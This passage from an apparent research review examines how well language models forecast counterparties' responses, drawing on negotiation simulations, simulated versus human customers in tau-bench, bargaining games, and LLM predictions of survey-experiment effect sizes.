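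### Simulating the replies

In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model simulates the results of its own possible messages before sending one. In one game, a seller with a cost of 43 and a buyer with a budget of 63 repeatedly haggle over the same item. Before each message, the model generates five strategies and writes a message for each. An opponent model, which is a language model given the earlier negotiations and instructed to imitate the opponent, then helps to simulate the rest of the negotiation after each message. The system sends the message with the highest simulated reward. Each simulated reward is in effect an intervention forecast, since it predicts what the model will earn if it sends that message.

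The table shows how much this method and two simpler ones changed the average reward, compared with the same model unaided. Gemini 2.5 Flash played the other side. The margins of error range from about 1.5 to 3.1 points.

| Model and role | Simulates replies with an opponent model | Judges the five messages without simulation | Imagines all five negotiations in one response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, buyer | +3.0 | +0.7 | 0.0 |
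| Claude Sonnet 4, seller | +2.8 | +2.1 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3, buyer | +10.0 | +4.1 | +2.6 |
| Qwen3, seller | +18.5 | +18.1 | +11.1 |
| Llama 3.3, buyer | +4.8 | −1.8 | +0.3 |
| Llama 3.3, seller | +14.7 | +10.6 | +5.3 |

Simulation did best in every row, but its lead over judging the messages was clear only when Qwen3 or Llama 3.3 was the buyer. Much of the gain for sellers seems to come from having several different messages to choose from.

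The car study may have found no advantage in knowing more about the other side because Cosentino and colleagues gave the negotiator a list of priorities, without a model of how the other side would reply, and left it to work out how to use the list. In the system of Liu and colleagues, the model has to consider several messages and their likely consequences, and the choice between them is automatic. Cosentino and colleagues suggest better models of the other side's responses and explicit search over sequences of offers. Other differences between the studies may also matter, since haggling over a price is much simpler than negotiating a ten-term contract, and a model that meets the same opponent repeatedly can learn its habits. Running the simulation method on the car negotiations would show how much each difference matters.

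Liu and colleagues also checked the simulations directly by comparing the message that ranked best against the opponent model with the one that ranked best against the actual opponent. The two agreed more often as the history of past negotiations grew. This check branches over alternative messages and comes closer to testing intervention forecasts than anything in the crisis games. However, it covers only the choice of message, so a model could rank all five messages correctly and still badly overestimate what each would earn.

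The simulated rewards may be too optimistic here, because the instructions tell the opponent model to assume the best outcome for the negotiator whenever it is uncertain how the opponent would reply. This optimism makes the negotiator try things it might otherwise avoid, which is useful when it will face the same opponent again. But it also makes the simulated rewards unreliable as probabilities or expected values. An evaluator who wants unbiased forecasts should ask for them separately.

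Liu and colleagues prove a limit on how far errors in the opponent model can distort a forecast. Let ε be the most by which the opponent model can misstate the probability of any set of replies at a given turn. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error in the forecast reward is at most the sum of the ε values over the opponent's remaining turns:

|forecast reward − true expected reward| ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ.

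If five replies remain and ε is 0.05 for each, the forecast can be wrong by up to 0.25. This bound assumes that the simulation gets the model's own later moves right, and a small ε is hard to guarantee in free text.

### Counterparties that always end the same way

A test of intervention forecasts needs a counterparty whose behaviour depends on what the forecaster does. *Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026) shows that language models can seem to meet this requirement when they don't. In three scenarios, a public authority and several interest groups negotiated a regulation or an emergency plan for up to 15 turns. If they didn't agree, the authority decided. Andric ran the scenarios with models from Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI. Of the 315 negotiations in which the agents kept no structured notes, 314 ended without agreement.

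Switching on the models' reasoning modes still produced no agreements in 135 runs, but it made the negotiations look more productive. In the electricity scenario, agents built on DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning softened their positions in 14 of 15 runs and never followed the same path twice, yet none of the 15 ended in agreement.

Under the same rules, 116 of 135 runs with Gemini 3.1, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-4.1 ended in agreement when each agent kept short private notes on its own and the others' concessions, the state of the talks, its opponents and the open issues. The same notes had no effect when they were supplied to the agents instead of written by them.

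This seems to conflict with the car study, where making negotiators write down their trades led to fewer deals. But the trade plan covered a single offer, while Andric's agents updated their notes every turn and, without notes, saw only the last five turns. The notes also had headings for concessions, which may have encouraged agents to make them. Andric counts a negotiation as a compromise when at least two parties keep conceding towards the end, so encouraging concessions would directly raise the agreement rate.

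The agents without notes are nearly useless as counterparties for testing forecasts. A forecaster that always gave agreement a probability of 0 would have an average Brier score of about 0.003 on those 315 runs, which is almost perfect. If the forecaster's actions can't change the outcome, the true treatment effect is always zero, and a model that ignores the effects of its actions will predict it correctly every time.

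Before comparing forecasters, the evaluator should test the counterparty by running each scenario many times. She should check that the endings vary and that at least some of the alternative actions change how often each ending occurs. She should then compare every forecaster with one that always reports the average rate. Reading the transcripts is not enough, as the DeepSeek runs show. A high agreement rate is not a good sign in itself either. Gemini 3.1 with notes agreed in all 30 runs of the two financial scenarios, and Andric considers universal agreement as implausible as universal failure.

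### When the forecaster resembles the counterparty

When a model accurately forecasts the replies of a simulated buyer that is a copy of itself, it may have understood the buyer, or it may have predicted what it would say itself. Predicting its own replies works against a copy but may fail against a different model or a person, so a test that uses copies can overstate how well the forecasting ability carries over to them.

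But resemblance doesn't guarantee good forecasts. In *Automated Social Science* (2024), Manning, Zhu and Horton had GPT-4 design social experiments, such as two people bargaining over a mug, and run them on simulated people, also played by GPT-4. They then asked GPT-4 to predict the effects it would find. It usually got the direction right, but the predicted effects were on average 13.2 times too large. A few predictions can inflate such an average when the true effects are tiny, since predicting 0.5 for a true effect of 0.01 is 50 times too large. Still, this study directly tested forecasts of treatment effects, and GPT-4 did badly even though it was predicting its own simulated behavior.

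One likely reason is that playing a part once is much easier than knowing the average result of playing it a hundred times under two conditions. GPT-4 could produce one plausible reply from a buyer without knowing how often such a buyer would refuse. Its predictions of auction prices improved greatly when it saw a statistical model fitted to the simulated results. Evaluators should decide whether the forecaster may run copies of the counterparty while forecasting. If so, it can try each action and count the results, so the test measures its use of a simulator rather than its judgement.

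*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) found that models can have an advantage in predicting themselves. The researchers trained one model to predict features of its own answers to hypothetical questions, and trained a second model on the same record of those answers. The first model's predictions were more accurate, even when the second model was more capable in general. This held for simple questions but not for more complex tasks. But *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) studied 21 open models and found no sign that a model's statements about language matched its own internal probabilities better than they matched a very similar model's.

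These results conflict on whether models have special access to themselves, but evaluators have a problem either way. If similarity is enough to help a model predict the counterparty, a closely related model also has an unfair advantage. When both negotiators were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Liu and colleagues used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the opponent model "to avoid self-modeling bias", but this is a weak control because the two models are closely related. Their results with Claude, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 are more informative. Each of those models imitated a Gemini opponent, and the gains show that a model can usefully simulate an opponent from another company.

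A model can also misjudge a rival by assuming that the rival resembles it. Claude tended to act more aggressively than it had signalled. GPT-5.2 interpreted this as a failure of self-control, but Claude's private reasoning showed that it was often deliberate. Payne calls this projection, and suggests that GPT-5.2, which valued consistency, could not imagine a rival that chose to be inconsistent. Assuming that a rival intends to be consistent would have helped GPT-5.2 predict a copy of itself.

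To measure the advantage of resemblance, the evaluator can have every model forecast every other model as well as itself, from the same saved states. Here is an invented example with average Brier scores for models from two different families:

| Forecaster | Counterparty A | Counterparty B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Model B | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Model A scores 0.06 better on itself than on B, but B may simply be harder to predict. It also predicts itself 0.06 better than B predicts it, but A may be the better forecaster. Suppose each score is the sum of a part for the forecaster's skill and a part for the counterparty's difficulty, less an advantage s when the two are the same model. Then

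s = ½ [(0.20 + 0.20) − (0.14 + 0.18)] = 0.04.

Skill and difficulty each appear once in both brackets, so they cancel. In this example, two thirds of A's apparent advantage in forecasting itself comes from resemblance. The evaluator can do the same calculation with errors in forecast treatment effects, and add smaller models from the same family to see whether they share the advantage.

The crisis tournament almost has this design, since each model played the other two and itself. But each model played itself only once, and the games went through different situations, so a comparison would be very noisy. A better version would withhold the counterparty's name and take its saved states from games between models of a third family, so that no forecaster recognises its own style in the history.

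Even this control can't remove the effect of habits that models from all companies share. Across the 21 crisis games, no model chose any of the eight actions that involved making a concession, from a symbolic gesture to surrender. Any of the three models could have predicted this about its rivals from what it would do itself, and crossing the families would not have revealed that it had done so.

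The evaluator can test for shared habits by building counterparties that behave differently, for example by training a copy of one model to make concessions when it is losing. The forecaster would see several turns and then forecast the next one. If it has seen three concessions and still rates a fourth as almost impossible, it is probably predicting what it would do in the counterparty's place.

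## The same task with simulated and with real people

Habits that all models share matter most when a model stands in for a person. Comparing models with one another can't fully reveal these habits, so researchers have to run the same task with people. They call the difference between results with simulated and with real counterparties the sim-to-real gap, a term from robotics. The cleanest way to measure it is to keep the task and the system under test fixed and change only who responds. The best example of this design comes from customer service. Bargaining studies mostly compare groups of people with groups of models, which leaves more possible explanations for any difference in results.

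### Replacing the simulated customer

In tau-bench, the customer-service test with a database and a written policy, a language model normally plays the customer. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead recruited 451 adults in the United States through the paid-study website Prolific to play the customer. Participants read the customer's instructions and then chatted with the agent, which was always GPT-5.2. Three separate groups each covered the same 165 retail and airline tasks, producing 495 conversations. Zhou and colleagues then had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks with the same agent.

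They compared the customers' behaviour on four dimensions:

- Communication style: how long, varied and polite the messages are.
- Information pattern: how much the customer reveals per message, and how early.
- Clarification: how often the customer hedges, sounds certain, asks questions or challenges the agent.
- Error reaction: how often the customer shows frustration, accuses the agent or switches to a different request.

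Each dimension averages several measures, mostly counts of words or phrases. If a model's average on a measure is M and the people's average is H, the model's score is

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H).

A behaviour scores 100 if its average is the same for people and the model. GPT-4o used a polite expression such as "please" in 49.0 percent of its messages, compared with 15.3 percent for people, which gives a score of 48. The score depends only on the ratio of the two averages, so a behaviour scores 67 whether it appears in 1 percent of people's messages and 2 percent of the model's, or in 30 percent and 60 percent. Small changes in rare behaviours can therefore have a large effect on the results.

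Zhou and colleagues also compared outcomes. They sorted the tasks into five bins by difficulty and, within each bin, compared the agent's success rate with the simulator to its success rate with people:

outcome gap = Σ (tasks in bin / all tasks) × |success rate with simulator − success rate with people|.

They call this the expected calibration error. In effect, the success rate with the simulator serves as a forecast of the success rate with people. Suppose the agent succeeds on 90 percent of 100 easy tasks with the simulator and 80 percent with people, and on 30 percent of 65 hard tasks with the simulator and 40 percent with people. The overall success rates differ by only 2 percentage points, but the outcome gap is 0.10, because errors on different tasks can cancel within a bin but not across bins.

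Finally, people and models rated the same conversations in a survey, and Zhou and colleagues scored how closely the ratings agreed. Their User-Sim Index is the average of the four behaviour scores, the rating score, and 100 × (1 − outcome gap). The first row of the table compares the groups of people with one another:

| Who plays the customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Error reaction | Ratings | Outcome gap | Index |
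|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 73.7 | 0.111 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 0.172 | 73.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 75.1 | 0.101 | 61.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 0.081 | 60.3 |
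| Claude Opus 4 | 32.6 | 71.9 | 46.6 | 44.9 | 73.4 | 0.139 | 59.2 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best simulator, but it scored 76.0, well below the 92.7 for people. A simulator can also do well on one component and poorly on another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the smallest outcome gap of any model, no larger than the gap between groups of people, yet it scored near the bottom on the index because it behaved so differently from people. GPT-5.1 scored highest on error reaction, but success rates with it differed from those with people by an average of 17 percentage points.

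More capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers. The index tended to rise within OpenAI's GPT series, from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. But Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13 points below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Claude Opus 4 scored below Claude 3 Haiku. All of these models now have successors, which may behave differently, so the results only give reason not to assume that a newer model is a more realistic customer.

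### Customers who make things easy

Simulated customers typically write full, polite sentences and volunteer information. In one retail task, a person trying to return an air purifier replied to a request for identification with just a name and postcode. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote a complete sentence and added that it didn't remember its order number, which the agent had also asked for. GPT-4o sent three messages in its conversation, while the person sent eight. Across all tasks, 1.0 percent of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0 percent of people's.

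Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, found something similar when users asked an assistant for help with planning. They collected 2,124 conversations from 146 people and 1,856 from simulated users with 85 profiles. The topics were travel, recipes, gifts and learning a skill. People more often worked through a problem step by step, while simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start, except when choosing gifts. The two groups also differed in their feedback, their language, and how well they noticed when the assistant made something up.

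This comparison is less controlled than the tau-bench study. The people worked on 79 tasks and the simulated users on only 22. The people also talked to assistants from several companies, whereas the simulated users talked only to GPT models. Some of the differences in behaviour may therefore come from the tasks or the assistants.

Simulated customers also seem less likely to push back. In one airline task, the agent looked up the wrong reservation. The human customer objected, and later repeated that it was the wrong reservation. GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised for its uncertainty and told the agent to add bags to a booking the agent had just said was for a different trip. Overall, GPT-4o switched to a different request in 19.1 percent of its messages, compared with 8.4 percent for people.

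The evidence for this reluctance is weaker than the evidence about information. Zhou and colleagues picked the examples to illustrate a pattern, and their error-reaction counts include every message, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake. DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-5.1 also came close to people on these counts. To learn how simulators react to errors, an evaluator would need to insert the same error into saved conversations and compare the next replies.

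### Higher success rates

The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8 percent with the most favourable one. Zhou and colleagues describe the simulators as an "easy mode" for the agent. The 14-point difference is the largest among many simulators, so it overstates the typical gap.

Their explanation is plausible, since an agent that receives all the information at once has fewer chances to go wrong. But they didn't vary one behaviour at a time, so they can't say how much each contributes. The agent succeeded less often with each of the four models specially trained to imitate users or human behaviour than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following complicated role-play instructions. One model, UserLM-8B, sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.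 If cooperation raises the success rate and confusion lowers it, a simulator that is both too cooperative and confused could produce the same success rate as people.

Telling a simulator to be more difficult didn't solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and get frustrated after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 percent, closer to the 11 percent for people. But the share of messages with hedging rose from 7 to 13 percent, further from the 6 percent for people. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the outcome gap grew from 0.18 to 0.29. The experiment is small, and another prompt might work better, but it shows that making one behaviour more realistic can make others less so.

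People paid to play customers are also an imperfect standard. They have no fare or refund to lose, so a real customer might argue for longer. But a participant has to find the customer's details in a panel of instructions, while a real customer already knows her own email address and may offer it sooner. The gap between simulated and actual customers could therefore be larger or smaller than the measured one. The researchers also kept only the conversations in which GPT-5 judged that the participant had followed instructions and answered the survey carefully. This may have removed some of the least cooperative people, which would make the measured gap too small.

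The choice of agent could also matter. When Zhou and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and reran five of the simulators, the simulators kept roughly the same ranking. But no people talked to the new agent, so we don't know how the gap between simulated and real people would change.

### What counts as a good outcome

A forecast that an action will satisfy a customer can resolve differently depending on who judges the outcome. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's likeness to a human 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-level scale. It was also 0.83 points more positive, on a five-point scale, about using the agent again, but slightly harsher than people about whether the agent had completed the task. An evaluator who used GPT-5.1 to resolve forecasts about repeat business would overcount the customers willing to return.

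Replacing the simulated judge with tau-bench's software doesn't solve this. When the software marked a conversation as a failure, people judged it a success 70.6 percent of the time. When the software marked a conversation as a success, people judged it a failure or only partly successful 33 percent of the time. Some of this disagreement may come from known faults in tau-bench's tasks and scoring. The customer and the software also have different information, so a customer may be pleased with a change that the airline's policy forbids, or annoyed by a correct refusal. Evaluators should therefore ask separately whether an action will achieve the permitted result and whether it will please the customer.

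### Better offers or easier acceptance

Acceptance is more directly observable in bargaining. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 216 people with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and purpose-built Bayesian agents in a game where three players trade coloured chips. Each player starts with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player has private values between $0.10 and $1.00 for the other colours. A player who values blue chips at $0.90 can gain by buying them from someone who values them at $0.20.

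On each turn, one player proposes a trade and the other two accept or refuse. If both accept, the game picks one of them at random. The people played 144 games, and Qian and colleagues gave groups of models and groups of Bayesian agents the same starting positions. People received their winnings from one of their two games in cash, so they had a small stake in the result.

In the version with three colours, GPT-4o achieved about 62 percent of the largest possible total gain and people achieved 59 percent, but they traded very differently. People usually offered about as many chips as they requested, and their proposals were more likely to fail than the models' proposals. The language models often offered more chips than they requested, sometimes five times as many, and other models in their group usually accepted.

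The models received better offers than the people did, so their higher acceptance rate may not mean that they accept more readily. Suppose people and models have identical standards, accepting generous offers 80 percent of the time and balanced ones 40 percent of the time. If one in five offers to people is generous and the rest are balanced, people will accept 48 percent of offers. If four in five offers to models are generous, models will accept 72 percent. The 24-point difference comes entirely from the offers.

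Qian and colleagues never mixed the groups, so their results can't separate the two explanations. To separate them, an evaluator would have to make the same offer, from the same point in a game, to both people and models, which is the comparison needed for an intervention forecast.

The Bayesian agents show how such a forecast can go wrong. For each possible trade, they estimate the probability that someone will accept and multiply that probability by their own gain. They assume that other players accept any trade that brings those players an immediate benefit, and they revise their estimates after each response.

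Suppose such an agent values blue chips at $0.90 and considers offering four green chips for five blue. Another player benefits if she values blue chips at less than $0.40, and the probability of that is 1/3 at the start of the game. The chance that at least one of two players accepts is therefore 1 − (2/3)² = 0.56, and the expected gain is 0.56 × $2.50 = $1.39. An offer of five for five has a 0.69 chance of being accepted and an expected gain of $1.38, so the agent offers four for five.

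Other Bayesian agents accept whenever they benefit, so the forecast is right for them. But if people dislike uneven trades and each accepts this one with probability 1/4, the chance that someone accepts falls to 0.44 and the expected gain to $1.09, so the even trade would have been better. Such a dislike is plausible, because people preferred balanced proposals and several told the researchers that they tried to be fair. The experiment didn't test it, though, because no Bayesian agent ever made an offer to a person.

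### Prices and concessions

Simulated sellers can be very easy to bargain down. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) studied the sale of a house with an asking price of $240,000. The buyer would pay at most $235,000 and the seller would accept no less than $225,000, but neither knew the other's limit. The researchers took data on people from a 2023 study and had each of four small OpenAI models negotiate with itself 100 times.

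People settled at a median of $230,000, halfway between the seller's minimum and the buyer's maximum. GPT-4.1-nano settled at $228,500 and o4-mini at $226,300, while GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini both settled at $225,000, the seller's minimum, which gives the buyer all the gains from the sale. Sellers played by three of the four models often revealed their minimum early, despite instructions not to. A model that practised against these sellers would learn that an offer of $225,000 usually works. The median prices don't show how often people would accept that offer, though, since few may have received it as a final offer.

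Shah and colleagues also tried to describe how each side concedes by fitting a curve to its offers,

offer in round x = d + b tanh(ax − c).

The curve starts flat, rises or falls, then flattens again. The parameter a sets how fast the offer changes, b is half the total change, c sets when most of the change happens, and d is the level around which the offers move. The rigidity index is 1 − 1.32/(|a|T), where T is the number of rounds. It is close to 1 if the negotiator makes its concessions in a short burst and close to 0 if it spreads them out. The median index was 0.64 for human buyers and 0.008 for GPT-4.1-mini buyers.

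These figures deserve less weight than the prices. The curve has four parameters, but the negotiations lasted only five or six rounds on average, so many curves could fit the same offers. Shah and colleagues also use "rigidity" elsewhere for a different quantity, the share of turns without a concession, and they use "anchor" both for d and for a negotiator's first offer.

The simulated sellers didn't concede easily under every prompt either. When Shah and colleagues gave the buyer a strong alternative and little time pressure, o4-mini settled at $235,000, the worst possible price for the buyer. After they removed the description of the house and comparable sales, it settled at $225,000. A forecaster could therefore learn opposite lessons from the same model about what sellers accept, depending on details of the prompt.

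### Stronger models and students

The comparison can also favour the models. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used negotiation exercises from business-school courses, with students as the human participants. It measured the surplus from each deal, meaning how much better off the two sides were than if they had made no deal.

In one exercise, an employer and a job candidate negotiated several terms at once, so both could gain by trading concessions. Twenty-three pairs of students achieved 87.4 percent of the largest possible surplus on average. Two copies of GPT-5 achieved 96.0 percent, and two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved 75.4 percent. The human sample is small, but both differences from the students were statistically significant. An evaluator who used the models in place of people would overestimate the surplus people create with GPT-5 and underestimate it with Gemini.

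How a model compares with people can depend on the software used with it. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 achieved 80.0 percent, significantly less than the students. When Zhu and colleagues added a program that had the model track the negotiation and plan each round, it achieved 90.3 percent, which they could not distinguish from the students' result.

Students also negotiated against GPT-5. In a property sale, they completed 89 sessions, and 92.1 percent ended in a deal. Zhu and colleagues analysed 68 of them, chosen so that each side spoke first equally often and half of the sessions used the planning program. GPT-5 captured 60.3 percent of the surplus. In a hiring exercise with several terms, students completed 55 sessions, and 92.7 percent ended in a deal. In the 40 analysed, the students captured 53.8 percent of the surplus, but chance could easily explain their lead (p = 0.27).

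GPT-5 clearly did better in the property sale, but the students always played the seller, so some of its advantage could have come from being the buyer. We also can't tell from the sessions whether GPT-5 is a realistic buyer, because no student played that role. A cleaner test would keep the same seller and replace GPT-5 with a human buyer.

People reached deals more than 92 percent of the time, which shows that they seldom refuse when a good deal is available. In Zhu and colleagues' negotiations between different models, which included the hiring exercise and two others, deal rates ranged from 78.9 to 96.5 percent without the planning program. The exercises only partly overlap, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it doesn't suggest that models always agree more often than people.

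Models can also say different things from people in the same situation. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 rounds of messages from human games and had three models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, write a reply in place of one player. Another language model labelled the replies for eight tactics, such as discussing moves, building rapport, apologising and giving compliments. All three models shared personal thoughts and reassured their partner less than people did. Models may therefore offer too little reassurance when they play allies, even if they seem too polite when they play customers.

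The shortfall in personal thoughts is less certain because the labelling models agreed less with human experts on that tactic. Li and colleagues also found that fine-tuning the models on 18,420 messages from human games brought their tactics closer to people's, but they used only messages from periods in which the player gained territory. Training on those messages might produce a good negotiator, but an evaluator who wants realistic counterparties also needs ones that negotiate badly. The models never continued a game after replying, so we can't tell from the study whether more human-like messages lead to more human-like responses or moves.

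### What a forecaster would learn

If simulated counterparties accept more and object less than people do, a model that learns acceptance rates from simulated counterparties will overstate how often people accept. This is an inference from the studies described here, none of which trained a forecaster on simulators and then tested its forecasts on people.

The evidence that simulators agree too readily is mixed. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) reports that Kirshner and colleagues found language models bargaining over supply contracts reached deals more often than people. O'Neill and colleagues' board game gave weak evidence of the same tendency, but Andric's agents almost never reached agreement unless they kept notes. Researchers therefore have to check whether a simulator is too agreeable each time they change the model, prompt or task.

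The customer-service results show how large the error could be, if we treat the agent's success as the outcome to forecast. Suppose one forecaster gives every conversation a 0.778 chance of success, the rate with the most favourable simulator, and another gives 0.636, the rate with people. Their expected Brier scores are:

| Forecast | Tested with that simulator | Tested with people |
|---|---|---|
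| 0.778 | 0.173 | 0.252 |
| 0.636 | 0.193 | 0.232 |

The forecaster that is wrong about people scores better in the simulator. An evaluator who selects or trains models on this test will therefore make them worse at forecasting people's responses, even if every simulated conversation resolves correctly. The difference in score is only 0.02, so she might not notice anything unusual.

A small difference in score can still lead to bad decisions, especially if simulated buyers are most forgiving of the actions that real buyers dislike most. In the van example, real buyers accept a firm offer with probability 0.4 and a soft one with probability 0.6. Suppose simulated buyers accept them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.7, and a sale earns the seller £1,000 with the firm offer and £700 with the soft one. A model that learned from the simulated buyers would forecast average earnings of £600 from the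 firm offer and £490 from the soft one, so it would choose the firm offer. With real buyers, the firm offer would earn £400 on average and the soft one £420. If the simulated buyers were too agreeable by the same amount for both offers, the estimated treatment effect on acceptance would be correct, but the model might still make the wrong choice because the two offers earn different amounts per sale.

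A forecaster can adjust the rates it sees in a sandbox when predicting how real people will behave. Language models learn about people from their training text, so a model might predict that real customers will be less patient than simulated ones. Evaluators can test for this by requesting two forecasts for the same action, one for the simulator and one for people. If the forecasts match even though the true rates differ, the model hasn't made the adjustment.

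Such a test needs some real responses, though far fewer than the simulated ones. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers each type of service and a range of difficulty. Vaccaro and Curhan suggest using small human samples to correct large sets of negotiations between models. To test forecasts of whether people will accept an offer, the evaluator could save negotiations just before an offer, randomly assign each participant one of the possible offers, and make the same offers to simulated counterparties. If people accept an offer about half the time and the simulator accepts it 60 percent of the time, she would need nearly 400 responses from people and as many from the simulator to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

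## Forecasts checked against experiments on people

Collecting several hundred new responses for every comparison is expensive, but researchers have already measured how thousands of actions affect people. In a randomised experiment, researchers randomly choose who receives a message, a payment or a training course, so the difference in average outcomes between the groups estimates the treatment effect. An evaluator can give a model the description of such an experiment without its results, ask it to predict the effect, and compare the prediction with the measured effect. This archive method doesn't need branching, because the experimenters already tried both actions on comparable people.

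### Simulating the participants or asking for the effect

Suppose an experiment tested whether a short message about flood damage raises support for a new tax, measured on a scale from 1 to 5. One way to predict the result is to simulate the participants. The evaluator writes profiles of 500 imaginary people, has the model answer the survey as each of them with and without the message, and subtracts one average from the other. If the average is 3.4 with the message and 3.1 without it, the predicted effect is 0.3 points. Alternatively, the evaluator can give the model the plan of the experiment and ask how much the message will raise average support.

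Researchers compare experiments that use different scales by dividing each effect by the standard deviation of the outcome, which measures how much people's answers vary. If the standard deviation is 1.2 points, a predicted effect of 0.3 points is 0.25 standard deviations (SD).

An advantage of simulation is that some errors cancel. If the simulated people all like taxes half a point too much, both averages are half a point too high and the difference stays the same. But if they also react too strongly to messages, the subtraction doesn't correct for that. A model that states the effect directly can allow for such a tendency and give a range to show its uncertainty, but it may get the size wrong. In Manning, Zhu and Horton's simulated experiments, GPT-4 usually predicted the direction of an effect correctly but greatly exaggerated its size.

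In an early direct test on people, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) had models forecast the effect sizes in a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions (*Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*). GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the measured effects, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. These figures come from a single experiment, so they don't show how well GPT-4 would do on other topics.

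### Seventy survey experiments

In July 2026, *Nature* published a study led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar that applied simulation to a much larger archive. The archive contains 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. The original researchers had preregistered every experiment, which means they recorded their plans in advance. According to *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, an article in the German newspaper taz, GPT-4 received each experiment's design and answer scales, along with profiles of imaginary participants that gave their age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and political outlook.

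GPT-4's predicted effects correlated strongly with the measured ones and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. But Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out that GPT-4 estimated the effects at about twice their real size. Human forecasters exaggerate in the same way, taz reports. Their errors must differ from GPT-4's in other respects, because combining the two sets of forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

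GPT-4 came out in 2023, and several generations of models have since replaced it. The study shows that even this older model could rank the effects of many survey treatments, but we can't infer from it how much current models overestimate such effects.

GPT-4 forecast 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are large studies that each test many interventions on the same outcome. Its forecasts correlated less strongly with the results than they did for the survey experiments, but about as strongly as pooled expert forecasts. The megastudies included field experiments, where people's behaviour may be harder to predict than their answers to a survey.

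Another plausible reason is that interventions aimed at the same outcome often have similar effects, so sampling error can scramble their order. Suppose the true effects have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points across interventions, and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points. A forecaster who knew every true effect would then have an expected correlation with the measured effects of only about

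√(2² / (2² + 2²)) = 0.71.

Evaluators should therefore compare a model's correlation with the highest one that the data allow.

Ashokkumar's team also tested whether GPT-4 could be misused to identify social media posts likely to make people less willing to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley warns that a model may refuse to write such posts but still help someone choose the most effective one from a list. Choosing requires only a ranking, so a model that exaggerates effect sizes can still be misused this way.

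### Right order, wrong sizes

Suppose a charity tests four new letters against its usual one, and a model forecasts how much each will raise the share of people who donate:

| Letter | Measured effect (percentage points) | Forecast (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 6 |
| D | 6 | 12 |

The correlation is 1 because the forecasts rise in proportion to the measured effects. But the mean absolute error is 3 points, the same as for forecasting no effect for any letter. Doubling every effect always gives the same error as forecasting zero, because both forecasts miss each effect by its full size. The model would score zero on Capture, the measure used in *CivWorldBench*.

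Whether this matters depends on the decision. A charity that wants the best letter will correctly choose D. But if a new letter must raise donations by 5 points to cover its extra cost, both C and D will look worthwhile based on the model's forecasts, and C will lose money.

GPT-4's predictions for the *Nature* archive have the same fault to a lesser degree. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, reanalysed 156 comparisons about which the original researchers had stated a hypothesis. Predicted and measured effects had a correlation of 0.81, but GPT-4's mean squared error was only 10 percent lower than if it had always predicted zero. Rescaling the predictions by a factor estimated from the other studies in the archive increased that reduction to 66 percent. Most of GPT-4's error on these comparisons therefore came from consistently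 exaggerating the effects, which an evaluator could correct using results from similar experiments.

Shao and colleagues also counted how often a prediction was demonstrably close to the measured effect, meaning that the 90 percent interval for the difference lay within 0.20 SD of zero. GPT-4's predictions met this standard in 58 comparisons. Predicting zero every time met it in 72, because many of the real effects were small. GPT-4's predictions still contained some information about the effects, since they met the standard in 16 comparisons where predicting zero did not. Equally noisy predictions with no information would have done so in only one or two.

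### Forecasts from research plans

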